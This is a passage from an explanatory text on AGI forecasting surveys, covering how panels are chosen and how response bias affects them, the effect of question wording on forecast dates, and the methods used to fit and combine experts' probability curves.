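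The years are medians. Three groups had a 50% year between 2048 and 2050, but the overall median was 2040, the same as that of the AGI conference-goers. They were 20% of the people invited and 42% of those who answered. If each group's median counts in proportion to the number of people invited, the average is about 2048. That is only a rough correction, since an average of medians is not the median of everyone, but it suggests that enthusiasm for answering brought the published date forward by several years. (A few people belonged to more than one group, and their answers count once for each.)

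Familiarity also contributed to the AGI group's eagerness. Müller and Bostrom had helped to organise or host the conferences from which the first two groups were drawn, so the attendees knew who was writing to them. However, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had given a keynote speech at the Thessaloniki conference, refused to take part and called the questionnaire biased and a waste of time. To find out whether sceptics like him had stayed away in large numbers, Müller and Bostrom picked 28 non-respondents at random from the Thessaloniki and most-cited groups and pressed them by email. Three answered, too few to show much about the non-respondents as a whole. The one from Thessaloniki gave a 50% year 55 years later than that group's median, and the two highly cited authors gave years that were on average 25 years earlier than theirs.

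The groups' 50% dates spanned ten years, a small spread given how differently they saw the field. They disagreed far more about what would happen next. The median AGI conference-goer gave a 90% chance that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within 30 years of HLMI, while the median highly cited author gave 50%. They also disagreed about the route. Among the AGI group, 46% picked whole brain emulation, the copying of a human brain in software, as one of the approaches that might contribute most, but none of the most-cited authors did. Agreement on a date therefore shows little about whether two groups expect HLMI to come about in the same way.

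### Where researchers studied and where they work

The 2016 AI Impacts survey found a much larger split among people who had all published at one of the same two machine learning conferences. Respondents with a first degree from Asia gave HLMI a 50% chance within 30 years (by 2046), while those with one from North America put that 50% chance at 74 years (by 2090). The gap was slightly wider between China and the United States, the two countries with the most respondents, at 28 and 76 years. Two surveys of the same conferences, one limited to the Asian group and the other to the North American group, could therefore have published dates 44 years apart.

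The survey grouped respondents by where they studied as undergraduates, and many of those educated in Asia had since moved to universities or companies elsewhere. Working conditions or access to information in their current country therefore can't fully explain the split. General optimism about AI doesn't seem to explain it either, because the size of the gap depended on the job. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* reports that respondents educated in Asia expected truck drivers to be replaced in about ten years, and those educated in North America in 11. For surgeons the estimates were 31 and 41 years, and for the automation of all occupations 104 and 169. The two groups roughly agreed about a task that engineers were already working on, and differed more as the milestone became larger and vaguer. Researchers educated in Europe expected machines to replace AI researchers sooner than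 both other groups did, but truck drivers later, so the three regions don't fit a simple ranking.

In the 2022 and 2023 rounds, Asian-educated researchers again expected HLMI significantly sooner, and AI Impacts has not explained why. Evidently, much besides being an AI researcher can influence a person's forecast.

The 2016 survey is less useful for comparing forecasts from universities and companies. Of its respondents, 82% worked in academia and 21% in industry (some did both), but the paper gives no separate HLMI date for each group. LEAP's comparison between fields is better evidence because its organisers recruited company staff as a separate group.

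### LEAP's mixture

In its first three waves, LEAP collected complete forecasts from 339 experts, in four groups, alongside superforecasters and members of the public.

| Group | Members | Where the organisers looked |
|---|---|---|
| Computer scientists | 76 | Most-cited AI authors, and authors of top-rated papers at leading conferences |
| AI industry staff | 76 | Contributors to leading models, and staff of well-funded AI companies |
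| Economists | 68 | Most-cited authors on AI and technology, a standing panel of US economists, and conferences on the economics of AI |
| Policy experts | 119 | Research staff of institutions that study AI policy and its effects |
| Superforecasters | 60 | The list kept by Good Judgment Inc., a forecasting company |
| Public | About 1,400 | Especially engaged participants in the institute's earlier studies |

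The organisers also invited people from *Time* magazine's lists of the 100 most influential people in AI, and accepted recommendations from earlier invitees. They sorted everyone by current employer, so a computer scientist who has moved to a company counts as industry. Of the 76 industry members, 20 work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. Most of the economists (54 of 68) are professors.

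Policy experts make up 35% of the expert panel. When Murphy and colleagues calculate results for experts as a whole, they give each of the four fields a quarter of the weight, so the policy group's size gives it no extra influence. Equal weights are easy to defend because they favour no field, but a reader who thinks AGI is mainly a technical question could reasonably give the computer scientists half the weight.

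The invitation list and the panel differed in two other ways that might affect the answers about AGI. People with ties to Effective Altruism, a movement that tries to direct resources to where they do the most good, were 14% of those invited and 28% of those who answered. The definition was broad and included anyone whose work focused on AI safety or catastrophic risks. Staff of the top AI laboratories were 18% of those invited but 8% of those who answered. Murphy and colleagues correct for this by giving less weight to answers from over-represented groups and more to answers from under-represented groups, until the panel resembles the list. The correction brought the Effective Altruism share to 12% and the laboratory share to 16%, and it barely changed the main results. This is somewhat reassuring, but the method can only balance recorded characteristics, and no one recorded what the invitees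 already thought about AGI.

Experts in the four fields made similar forecasts. Murphy and colleagues compared each pair of fields on every question where a higher or lower answer clearly meant more AI progress, and found a statistically significant difference in 32 of 408 comparisons. At the threshold they used, chance would produce about 20. Economists were not noticeably more sceptical than the rest, nor were industry staff more excited. Comparisons between groups of 60 to 120 people can miss modest differences, and these were mostly questions about the next five to 15 years. But if working at an AI company were enough to make someone expect AGI in two or three years, the industry staff's forecasts should have shown some sign of it. The company leaders' dates are unusual even compared with those of other people in the industry.

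The Forecasting Research Institute published its 2026 expert date for AGI itself without breaking it down by field. Given the earlier results, a breakdown would probably show small differences between fields and large ones within them.

### Superforecasters against specialists

In 2022 the two kinds of forecaster seemed much further apart. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts to forecast threats to humanity over four months. They worked in teams, and the tournament rewarded them for accurate forecasts and for written arguments that improved other people's forecasts. One question was when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. Hadshar reports that the median superforecaster gave a 20.5% chance of this by 2050, while the median domain expert, someone who specialised in the question's subject, gave 46%.

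There were only five domain experts, so their median is one person's answer. With experts from other fields included, the group had between 12 and 15 people and its median was almost the same, at 45.5%.

The table uses these two numbers to show how a panel's average forecast would change with its mix of superforecasters and domain experts. It assumes that everyone in a group gives the group's median answer, and that the chance of AGI rises in a straight line between 2050 and 2100, which gives a rough estimate of the year it reaches 50%.

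| Superforecasters : domain experts | Chance by 2050 | Chance by 2100 | Approximate 50% year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters only | 20.5% | 75% | 2077 |
| 4 : 1 | 26% | 77% | 2074 |
| 1 : 1 | 33% | 81% | 2068 |
| 1 : 4 | 41% | 85% | 2060 |
| Domain experts only | 46% | 87% | 2055 |

Moving from four superforecasters per expert to four experts per superforecaster raises the chance by 2050 from 26% to 41%, and the chance reaches 50% 14 years earlier, even though every individual forecast stays the same. Using everyone who answered the question, about 30 superforecasters and five domain experts, would have produced 24%. A median would be even more sensitive to the mix when the two groups are nearly equal in size. It would be 20.5% with 60 superforecasters and 40 experts, and 46% with those numbers reversed.

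A larger survey after the tournament found a smaller gap between the two groups. Asked for the chance of AGI by 2070, 78 superforecasters gave a median of 13%, against 20% for 23 domain experts. The survey defined AGI differently again, as AI that could cheaply replace all human labour or bring about an equally profound change. With this definition, superforecasters gave AGI a lower chance by 2070 than they had given it by 2050 in the tournament. The change in wording made more difference to their answers than the choice of group did. The survey also offered no reward for accuracy, so respondents may have put less effort into their answers.

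By 2026 the order had reversed, with the median superforecaster on LEAP expecting AGI three years earlier than the median expert. After allowing for the chance that AGI doesn't arrive before 2100, superforecasters give it roughly 40% by 2047, and experts give it the same by 2050. The experts' figure is close to the 46% experts gave in 2022, while the superforecasters' has about doubled. The panels and the definitions both changed in between, so these figures don't track how the same people's views changed. The same people did answer LEAP's question about AI's effect on society more than once, and the superforecasters' average rose about twice as much as the experts' in nine months.

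In LEAP's first three waves, superforecasters were usually more cautious than experts when the two groups differed. Murphy and colleagues could not distinguish the groups on 69% of the forecasts, and superforecasters expected less progress on 26% and more on 4%. The median expert thought self-driving vehicles would provide 20% of US ride-hailing trips in 2030, while the median superforecaster thought 8%. But the median superforecaster expected drugs discovered with AI to make up 45% of new-drug sales in 2040, while the median expert expected 25%. Anyone who picks superforecasters to get a cautious panel may find that their caution depends on the question and the year.

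### Knowledge of AI or skill in forecasting

The case for choosing AI researchers is that they know the technology and have watched it develop, so they can tell which obstacles are close to being solved. But AI Impacts' own researchers call their respondents experts in AI research rather than AI forecasting, and point to studies in which specialists forecast their own subjects poorly. In a long-running study of political forecasts, experts did worse than crude statistical extrapolation. AI may be easier to forecast than politics, because progress in fields such as computer hardware, genomics and solar energy has been surprisingly regular. But that regularity would help anyone who looks at the trend, including people who can't build an AI model.

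Superforecasters seem to take more care than experts. The median superforecaster on LEAP spent 90 minutes on each of the first three surveys, compared with 44 minutes for the median expert. Superforecasters are also used to stating their beliefs as precise probabilities, which a researcher may never need to do in their work.

Their usual method may be weaker here. In its summary of the debates, one of the tournament's teams attributed its disagreement about AGI to what members were extrapolating from. Some projected the rapid progress of the previous year or two. Others took a longer view, noting that researchers had been making optimistic predictions about AI for some 75 years and had kept being wrong. The longer view is good practice for most forecasting questions, because most things that haven't happened yet don't happen next year either. But it works badly when something really has changed.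 General forecasting skill can't show whether it has, so a forecaster also needs to know something about the systems themselves.

The tournament's two groups argued for four months, with rewards for persuasion, and still disagreed. Each had heard the other's case, so missing information can't fully explain the gap. According to Murphy and colleagues, both groups had underestimated AI progress by 2025, so neither can claim that the years since the tournament have proved its method right.

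The groups are also less independent than they look. In their summaries, the teams cite Metaculus and the AI Impacts surveys as evidence, and one team suggests that it may be wise to defer to people who have thought hard about the subject. If superforecasters move towards the AI researchers' view because they have seen the researchers' survey, the two groups agree partly because one has followed the other. Forecasts of 2047 from one panel and 2050 from another therefore give a policymaker less evidence than two independent panels would.

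There is not yet a good reason to give most of the weight to either knowledge of AI or skill in forecasting. A long-range date needs both, because knowledge of AI should help more in judging whether current methods can reach the milestone at all, while forecasting skill should help more in turning doubts about that into probabilities. LEAP's organisers plan to test whether the people who are most accurate on short-run questions about AI also have distinctive views about the long run. Until there are results, publishing each group's answer separately, as LEAP does for experts and superforecasters, is better than combining them with weights that nobody can justify.

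### Whether the view of AGI came first

People chosen for their knowledge of AGI may have studied it because they already expected it soon. Someone who expects human-level AI within 20 years has a strong reason to work on it, go to conferences about it or study its dangers, while someone who thinks the idea is confused will work on something else and never be called an expert on it. A panel of specialists would then forecast early dates even if nothing they had learned supported those dates.

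People may choose a field because of what they already believe about AI. That could explain the early dates given by people at the 2012 AGI conference and the later dates given by the philosophers who went to hear Dreyfus, but two other explanations fit equally well. People may arrive undecided and adopt the views of those around them, or they may study the subject and find good reasons to expect AGI soon. Any of the three could also explain AI Impacts' finding that respondents who had thought more about the risks of AI gave higher chances of extremely bad outcomes. Only the third is a reason to trust specialists more than other people, and a single survey can't separate the three because it records what people believe now, not what they believed when they chose their field.

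Evidence from LEAP suggests that this kind of selection does not happen across whole professions. If people became economists or joined AI companies because of their views on AGI, those groups should forecast differently, and they hardly do. Giving less weight to people with ties to Effective Altruism also made no meaningful difference to the forecasts, although many of them chose their work because they take the risks of AI seriously. Selection is more likely in small groups that form around the question, such as the people who attend a conference on AGI or join a four-month tournament on existential risk.

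Researchers who publish at general AI venues did not choose their field for its connection with AGI, but fewer than one in 12 have thought about the date at length. People who have are rarely a neutral sample. A standing panel could reduce this problem by recruiting doctoral students before they specialise and asking them for an AGI date every year. If those who later went into AGI research had given early dates from the beginning, their forecasts would reflect who enters the field more than what they learned there.

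## Getting the chosen experts to answer, and keeping the panel comparable over time

Most experts invited to take part in a forecasting survey don't reply. In October 2023, AI Impacts emailed about 20,000 AI researchers for its Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), and 2,778 answered. Their 2047 date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) represents the view of AI researchers in general only if the thousands who didn't reply would have given similar answers. Repeated surveys are also hard to compare, because different people reply each time.

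### From the invitation to the dataset

The six venues for the 2023 survey were the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. AI Impacts wrote to each author individually. A shareable link would probably have spread fastest among people who already cared about the subject.

The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so that people's views on the dangers of AI would not affect whether they took part. But it named some of the organisers and linked to earlier rounds, so recipients could find out more.

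Before writing to everyone, AI Impacts tested payment on a tenth of the list. It offered half of this group $50 or an equal donation, and the other half nothing. The half offered payment replied at a substantially higher rate, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, so AI Impacts extended the offer to everyone. The survey took a median of 16 minutes. Most people received an announcement, an invitation and four reminders within two weeks. Reminders seem to make a large difference. In 2022, the response rate was 8% to 9% at first and reached about 17% after several reminders, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace's October 2025 defence of the survey's methods.

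Each respondent saw a random selection of the questions to keep the survey short, which is why only 1,714 of the 2,778 gave a usable HLMI forecast. Random assignment makes the result less precise but doesn't bias it, because chance alone decides who sees which question. On average, 96% of those who saw a question answered it.

| Stage of the 2023 survey | Number |
|---|---|
| Names collected from publications | About 21,800 |
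| Email addresses found | 20,066 |
| Addresses that worked | 18,459 |
| People who opened the survey | 3,270 |
| People who answered at least one question | 2,778 |
| People who finished | 2,650 |
| HLMI forecasts analysed | 1,714 |

The analysts also cleaned the answers. They removed forecasts in which the probability fell over time, such as a 50% chance by 2033 and a 30% chance by 2043, because a milestone can't become less likely to have happened. They also removed incomplete answers. When someone answered "2033" to a question about the number of years, the analysts changed it to 10. The cleaning removed at most 8% of the forecasts about milestones.

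For the December 2024 round, Portfolio reports 19,874 invitations and 2,052 responses, a rate of 10%. The organisers then removed people they had invited by mistake, almost a quarter of those who had replied, which left 1,580. Dividing 1,580 by 19,874 gives 8%, but this understates the response rate, because the people who didn't reply presumably also included many invited by mistake. The 15% rate for 2023 excludes addresses that bounced. Including them lowers it to 14%, which is still higher than the 2024 rate.

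These rates are normal for a survey of this kind. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* cites an analysis of 199 surveys with a median response rate of 26%, in which surveys sent to more than 20,000 people could expect about 10%. But a survey with a normal response rate can still be biased if the people who reply differ from those who don't, and adding respondents reduces only the random error. AI Impacts compares its work with a 2025 survey of AI researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues, which had 53% more respondents but a response rate of only 4%.

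### What the organisers know about the people who didn't reply

Non-response bias, the error that arises when people who answer a survey differ from those who don't, is hard to measure because the non-respondents' views are unknown. Their careers are public, though, so in 2023 the organisers looked up random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents online and compared their gender, region, citations, career length and type of employer.

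Company researchers were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. The overall response rate was 15%. People with at least 1,000 citations replied at 69% of that rate, women at about 66% (around 10 in every 100) and people from Asia at 84% (between 12 and 13 in every 100).

Most of these differences probably have little effect on the HLMI date, because most of the characteristics did not significantly predict it. Women were also only about a tenth of the researchers. Region does matter, since respondents who had taken their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else. They made up 39% of those who gave both a region and an HLMI forecast. If they replied at 84% of the overall rate, their true share of the list was about 46%. Raising their weight by seven percentage points would bring the combined date forward by a little under a year, from 2047 to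 about 2046. (The paper applies the 84% to people in Asia, while the FAQ applies it to people who studied there.)

This kind of correction, which LEAP's organisers also used, is called reweighting. Suppose an organiser invites 1,000 researchers, half of whom studied in Asia. If everyone replied, the Asian-educated half would give an average date of 2045 and the other half 2055, for an overall average of 2050. But only 60 of the Asian-educated researchers and 90 of the others reply. The average reply is 2051 because the Asian-educated are 50% of the list but only 40% of the replies. The organiser counts each Asian-educated researcher's reply 1.25 times and each other reply 0.83 times, which returns the average to 2050.

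Now suppose that researchers' expectations also affect who replies. In each region, half the researchers expect HLMI ten years before their region's average and half expect it ten years after, and the early half are twice as likely to reply. The organiser still receives 60 replies from one group and 90 from the other, so applies the same weights.

| What affects who replies | True average | Average of the replies | After reweighting by region |
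|---|---|---|---|
| Region only | 2050 | 2051 | 2050 |
| Region and expectations | 2050 | 2048 | 2047 |

In the second case, reweighting makes the answer worse. The shortage of Asian-educated researchers made the date later and the surplus of respondents who expect HLMI early made it earlier, so the two errors partly cancelled. Reweighting removes only the first error. The organiser can't tell from the replies which case applies. Correcting the second error would require knowing how many people on the whole list expect HLMI early, which is what the survey was meant to find out.

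The possible error is large when few people reply. If non-respondents would have given dates ten years later than respondents on average, the published date is 8.5 years too early at a 15% response rate and nine years too early at 10%. By comparison, the correction for region changed the date by less than one year.

### Whether worried people are more likely to answer

People who worry about AI have more reason than most to spend fifteen minutes on a survey about its future. A reader called lilly raised this objection when Grace (2024) summarised the 2023 results for an online forum in *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*. Many AI researchers are not very concerned about the risks, lilly argued, so they may never have opened the survey, and they would have answered differently if they had. Sarma and colleagues raise a similar doubt about researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve.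 Worried and optimistic researchers disagree about whether powerful AI would be good, but both probably expect it sooner than people who find the subject uninteresting, so too many of either would make the published date too early.

Grace's reply in the FAQ is mostly about a different result, the chance that advanced AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. The median answer in 2023 was 5% on most versions of the question. Her best evidence is that the median was also 5% among people who had thought "little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. They are unlikely to have taken the survey out of worry, so worried people can't be responsible for the 5% figure.

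The reply gives no matching comparison for HLMI dates, so the finding about risk can't simply be extended to them yet. Anyone could make that comparison from the anonymised data AI Impacts has published, which include how much thought respondents had given to the timing of HLMI. The 5% median is also unusually hard to shift. Grace calculates that the corrected median would still be 5% even if the least worried respondents had been the ones to drop out or skip the question, because so many people near the middle gave that answer. The HLMI date comes from averaging everyone's probabilities, so any group of missing people would move it at least slightly.

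Other parts of the reply also apply to dates. Of the people who answered at least one question, 95% finished the survey, so few can have left because they disliked the questions. The survey found that 7.6% had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive. Even if all of them had joined out of enthusiasm and given a date 20 years earlier than the rest, leaving them out would make the average only a year and a half later.

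Grace also tried different logos and affiliations on the 2022 invitations, including those of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is known for its warnings about AI. They made no systematic difference to the response rate. She says this was not a careful experiment, because she was changing other parts of the email at the same time, but if the names had strongly attracted people who recognised them, the effect would probably have been visible.

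The vague invitation does less to prevent selection bias in the forecast dates than in the answers about risk. Recipients could not tell from "the future of AI progress" that the survey would ask about extinction, but they could certainly tell that it would ask for forecasts. A researcher who thinks human-level AI is centuries away, or who considers such forecasts worthless, could delete the email for that reason. In 2024, AI Impacts gave non-respondents a link where they could explain why they had declined. Only 12 of many thousands did so. Two of them said, among other reasons, that they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research, such as support for slowing AI down. AI Impacts thinks it unlikely that opinions account for as much as a tenth of refusals, but 12 voluntary explanations aren't enough to confirm that, and people who say they have no time may often mean that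 they aren't interested enough to make time.

So the organisers have good evidence that a small group of worried people did not produce the survey's dates, but much less evidence against a mild tendency for sceptics to stay away. AI Impacts suggests testing for this tendency by paying some people much more than $50 and seeing whether the results change. If a large payment persuaded 40% of a random group to answer and their date was still close to 2047, the missing researchers would be much less of a worry. If the date moved to 2060, the bias would be clear, and the organisers could estimate its size.

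Payment cannot bring in people who were never on the list. Portfolio reports that the team that ran the 2024 survey thinks it probably under-represents researchers at frontier AI companies, the ones building the most advanced systems, because these companies publish less and less at the six venues. In 2023, company researchers who were on the list also replied less often than academics. It is unclear whether this makes the forecast date earlier or later. The heads of these companies expect human-level AI very soon, but company staff on the LEAP panel gave much the same forecasts as other experts.

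### Changed minds or changed panels

The departure of company researchers also affects comparisons over time. AI Impacts can invite everyone who published at the same venues each year and still end up with a different kind of researcher. In 2023, the survey also expanded from two venues to six.

| Round | Venues | Response rate | People analysed | 50% year for HLMI | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
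| 2016 | 2 | 21% | 352 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 2 | 17% | 738 | 2060 | 38 |
| 2023 | 6 | 15% | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 |
| 2024 | 6 | 10% | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 |

(For the 2022 round, Portfolio gives 2059 and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* gives 2060.) Most of the movement came in the 14 months between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when the list of venues tripled. The new venues may have brought in more optimistic people.

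However, the 2023 respondents who had published at one of the two original conferences and those who had published only at the four new venues gave 50% years for HLMI that were about three months apart. The new venues therefore explain almost none of the 13-year change. The two groups differed by about six years on the full automation of labor (FAOL), but the FAOL date moved by 48 years between the two surveys. They differed by more than a year on only two of the other milestones.

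A change in where respondents had studied can't explain the 13-year shift either. Going by the 2023 gap between the two groups, even replacing a panel with nobody educated in Asia with one educated entirely in Asia would bring the date forward by only 11 years. Chance is also an unlikely explanation. Among respondents asked for the year when the probability would reach 50%, the average answer, excluding the most extreme ones, fell by about 12 years, with a margin of error from about 8 to 17 years.

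Forecasts for single tasks also suggest that researchers had changed their minds. Both surveys asked about the same 32 tasks, such as folding laundry and writing a bestselling novel. On average the forecasts came only one year earlier in 2023, and for 11 of the tasks they moved later. They should have moved much more if the 2023 panel had simply contained more people who are optimistic about everything. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, and it may have changed researchers' views of machines in general more than their views of particular tasks. None of these checks can rule out that sceptics had become less willing to reply by 2023, but the effect would have to be large to produce a 13-year shift in 14 months.

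The smaller movements in the table are harder to interpret. The date barely changed between 2016 and 2022. Opinion may have been stable, or a change in the panel may have hidden a real shift. In 2016, researchers educated in Asia and in North America gave dates 44 years apart, so a shift of ten percentage points in the panel from one group to the other could move the date by about four years. The year with a 10% chance of HLMI did not follow the middle dates either, going from 2025 in the 2016 survey to 2029 in 2022 and 2027 in 2023.

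The five-year move in 2024 also deserves some caution. The venues stayed the same, but the response rate fell by about a third, and researchers at the leading companies were disappearing from the list. AI advanced quickly in 2024, so people may have changed their minds and forecast an earlier date, but a moderate change in who replied could also have moved the date by five years.

### Asking the same people again

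A survey can avoid most of these doubts by returning to people who have answered before. Zhang and colleagues did this in 2019. They invited 2,652 authors from the two original conferences, of whom 524 took part, and also recontacted people who had answered the first ESPAI in 2016, of whom 49 replied. Those 49 people's combined 50% year for HLMI had moved from 2062 to 2076 in three years, while the ESPAI date, from mostly different people, hardly changed between 2016 and 2022.

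That result was not statistically significant, and a rough calculation shows why 49 people are too few. Some respondents give dates centuries away, so one person's answer can easily change by decades. Assuming the changes have a standard deviation of 50 years, the average change for 49 people has a margin of error of 14 years either way, which is as large as the change Zhang and colleagues found. Reducing the margin to five years would have required about 380 people, more than answered the 2016 survey.

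The 49 were also about one in seven of the original respondents. They had agreed to take a long survey twice, so they may have been the people most interested in the subject. Surveying the same people again removes the problem of a changing panel only if most of them return.

LEAP has more returning members, with 264 people completing both its first and eighth waves. The experts' average rating of AI's effect on society by 2040 rose by 0.2 points between those waves, and a quarter of the 264 changed their rating by more than a point. If the changes follow a bell curve, the average change for a group of this size has a margin of error of about 0.1 points, so the rise is probably real. If the organisers had drawn a new group of 264 people each time, and ratings within each group had a standard deviation of 1.5 points (again an assumption), the margin would have been about 0.26 points, too wide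 to distinguish the same rise from chance.

Despite this precision, LEAP's comparison has two limits. LEAP had 399 experts and superforecasters in its first three waves, but the comparison covers only 264, which suggests that about a third had left or missed a wave by then. If the people who lost interest were those who thought AI would matter least, the comparison would show only how the committed members' views changed. Members also rated how much AI will matter by 2040, rather than forecasting when AGI will arrive. A member could raise that rating after seeing how fast companies were adopting today's systems, without changing their date for AGI.

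AI Impacts could get some of the benefits of both designs by asking past respondents for permission to link their answers and inviting them alongside a fresh sample in each round. If both groups gave HLMI dates five years earlier than the previous round's, researchers would very probably have changed their minds. If only the newcomers gave earlier dates, the shift would more likely be due to different people answering.

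## Wording the question and combining the answers into one date

Organisers can ask for a forecast date in two ways. A fixed-probabilities question asks in how many years the milestone will have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. A fixed-years question asks how likely the milestone is to be feasible within 10, 20 and 40 years.

A person with settled views should give matching answers to both questions, though real respondents are much less consistent. Suppose a researcher in 2023 answers the fixed-probabilities question with 6, 20 and 47 years. Asked the fixed-years question instead, they should say about 20% for 10 years, 50% for 20 years and 85% for 40 years. Plotted as probability against years, all these answers lie on one smooth curve.

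### Asking for years or for chances

In the 2023 ESPAI survey, AI Impacts randomly assigned half the respondents to each question format, and each person kept the same format throughout. For high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), it analysed 875 fixed-probabilities forecasts, in which respondents gave years, and 837 fixed-years forecasts, in which they gave chances. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that the chance of HLMI reached 50% after 17 years (2040) in the first group and after 34 years (2057) in the second. Pooling the two groups gives the published date of 2047.

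An organiser who had used only one format would therefore have published either 2040 or 2057. That 17-year difference is larger than the 13-year shift between the 2022 and 2023 rounds. The shift is still informative, because AI Impacts used both formats in both rounds. Even the fixed-years group's 2023 estimate of 34 years was shorter than the 2022 estimate of 37 years from both formats combined.

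The gap is already visible in the raw answers, which Adamczewski tabulates.

| Fixed-probabilities question | Median answer | Fixed-years question | Median answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| When will HLMI have a 10% chance? | In 5 years | How likely is HLMI within 10 years? | 10% |
| When will it have a 50% chance? | In 20 years | How likely within 20 years? | 30% |
| When will it have a 90% chance? | In 50 years | How likely within 40 years? | 50% |

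Respondents asked for the year when the chance would reach 50% (the fixed-probabilities question) put it 20 years away. Those asked for the chance within a given number of years (the fixed-years question) gave 30% for 20 years and did not reach 50% until 40 years. More ordinary milestones showed the same pattern. For the automation of retail sales jobs, the median fixed-years respondent gave a 50% chance by 2043, while about 85% of fixed-probabilities respondents put the 50% date in 2043 or earlier. Fixed-years questions also produced later dates in 2016 and 2022.

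Because AI Impacts assigned the formats at random, the format must be changing the answers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* does not explain how. Respondents may treat the numbers in the question as a hint. Someone who sees "10, 20 and 40 years" may take 40 years to be a reasonable distance for HLMI and spread their probabilities over that span, whereas someone asked for years has to supply their own scale. Numbers in a question can have large effects. The paper cites an experiment in which Karger and colleagues, who ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, asked college graduates how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe. The answers differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on whether the question included example odds of rare events. AI researchers are more used to probabilities and may be harder to sway.

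Asking when the chance of HLMI will reach 90% implies that it eventually will. Respondents could write "never", but few did. The fixed-years question makes it easy to answer 0% for all three periods, which may be why sceptics look more sceptical in that format. At least 15% of the respondents who were given fixed years put the chance of HLMI within 40 years at 10% or less, while at most 15% of the other group thought it would take more than 20 years for the chance to reach 10%.

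A third explanation, that unsure people lean towards "fifty-fifty" when asked for a probability, fits the data less well. It would explain why the fixed-years group gave only 50% for 40 years ahead, but it should also have raised their answers for 10 years ahead, which were low too.

AI Impacts could test whether the years offered affect forecasts by giving some respondents 10, 20 and 40 years and others 20, 50 and 100. If the longer list produced later forecasts, respondents would be taking their sense of timescale from the question. The survey's HLMI question already offers 40 years where the other milestones offer 50, because the organisers kept a mistake from an earlier round for consistency. But this difference can't be used to measure the effect, since no milestone appeared with both lists.

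Until someone finds out why the two formats give different dates, there is no good reason to call either one correct, but comparing surveys that used different formats is risky. Müller and Bostrom asked only for years, so their 2040 date might have been later if they had asked for probabilities. LEAP's panelists usually forecast a quantity, such as the share of work hours that AI will assist in 2030, by giving the values they think it has a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of staying below. If the panel's AGI question worked the same way, its 2050 date is more comparable to the 2040 that AI Impacts got from its fixed-probabilities group than to the published 2047.

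### From three answers to a curve

Both formats leave gaps in a respondent's forecast. A respondent who gives the chance for 10, 20 and 40 years has not given one for 25 years, and a respondent who names the years for 10%, 50% and 90% has not named one for 30%. AI Impacts has to fill in these gaps to combine the two groups, because one was given years and the other was given probabilities. It also has to fill them in to compare surveys, because "20 years from now" meant 2042 in one survey and 2043 in the next.

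The analysts therefore fit a curve to each person's three points. They use the gamma distribution, a family of curves that start at zero and rise towards 100%. The chance that the milestone has arrived within t years is

F(t) = [1 / (Γ(k) · θᵏ)] · ∫₀ᵗ xᵏ⁻¹ · e^(−x/θ) dx

where k sets the shape of the curve, θ stretches it over a longer or shorter period, and Γ(k) is a constant that makes the total come to 100%. When k is 2, the formula simplifies to

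F(t) = 1 − (1 + t/θ) · e^(−t/θ)

The researcher's curve in the earlier example has this form, with θ equal to 12. At 20 years, the formula gives 49.6%, or about an even chance.

To find the best curve for a real respondent, a computer tries different values of k and θ and keeps the pair with the smallest total error. If the person's three points are (t₁, p₁), (t₂, p₂) and (t₃, p₃), the error is

(p₁ − F(t₁))² + (p₂ − F(t₂))² + (p₃ − F(t₃))²

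A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it can pass exactly through two points but usually not through three. Adamczewski found that most of the fits were acceptable but over 15% were extremely poor. In the worst cases, the curve matched two points and missed the third. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve put it at 99.98%, which multiplied the odds by 777.

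He blames the way the analysts measured error. Squared error treats a move from 50% to 55% as equal to one from 94% to 99%, although the first barely changes the odds and the second raises them from about 16 to 1 to 99 to 1. He prefers the log loss, which adds up

−[p · log F(t) + (1 − p) · log(1 − F(t))]

over the three points and penalises mistakes near 0% and 100% much more heavily. He also tried a family of curves that he had developed himself, which pass through all three points exactly.

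Neither change made much difference to the combined result. Adamczewski says he does not fully understand why, but suggests that the many acceptable fits outweigh the bad ones. It probably also helps that the curves never ignored the 50% point, only the 10% or 90% one. The choice of curve hardly affects the headline date, but it matters when quoting a particular researcher or the group's 90% year.

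### Combining the curves

With a curve for every respondent, the analysts can read off each person's chance for any year and combine the chances into one. AI Impacts takes the ordinary average. If there are n respondents and Fᵢ(t) is the curve of respondent i, the group's chance is

P(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n

They repeat this for every year. The published date is the year in which P(t) reaches 50%, which was 2047 for HLMI in the 2023 survey.

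Averaging is only one way to combine probabilities. Suppose three respondents give HLMI chances of 90%, 40% and 5% by 2040. The average is 45%, and the median is 40%. Another method takes the geometric mean of the odds. It converts each probability p into odds, o = p / (1 − p), multiplies the odds together, takes the nth root, and converts the result back:

O = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n), and P = O / (1 + O)

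Here the odds are 9, 0.667 and 0.053. Their product is 0.316, the cube root is 0.681, and the group's chance is 0.681 / 1.681, or about 40%.

Now suppose the most sceptical respondent says 0.1% instead of 5%.

| Combining rule | 90%, 40% and 5% | 90%, 40% and 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 45% | 43% |
| Median | 40% | 40% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 40% | 15% |

The sceptic has gone from odds of 19 to 1 against HLMI to 999 to 1. The average hardly moves because the change is under five percentage points, and the median doesn't move because the middle person still says 40%. But the geometric mean falls by more than half.

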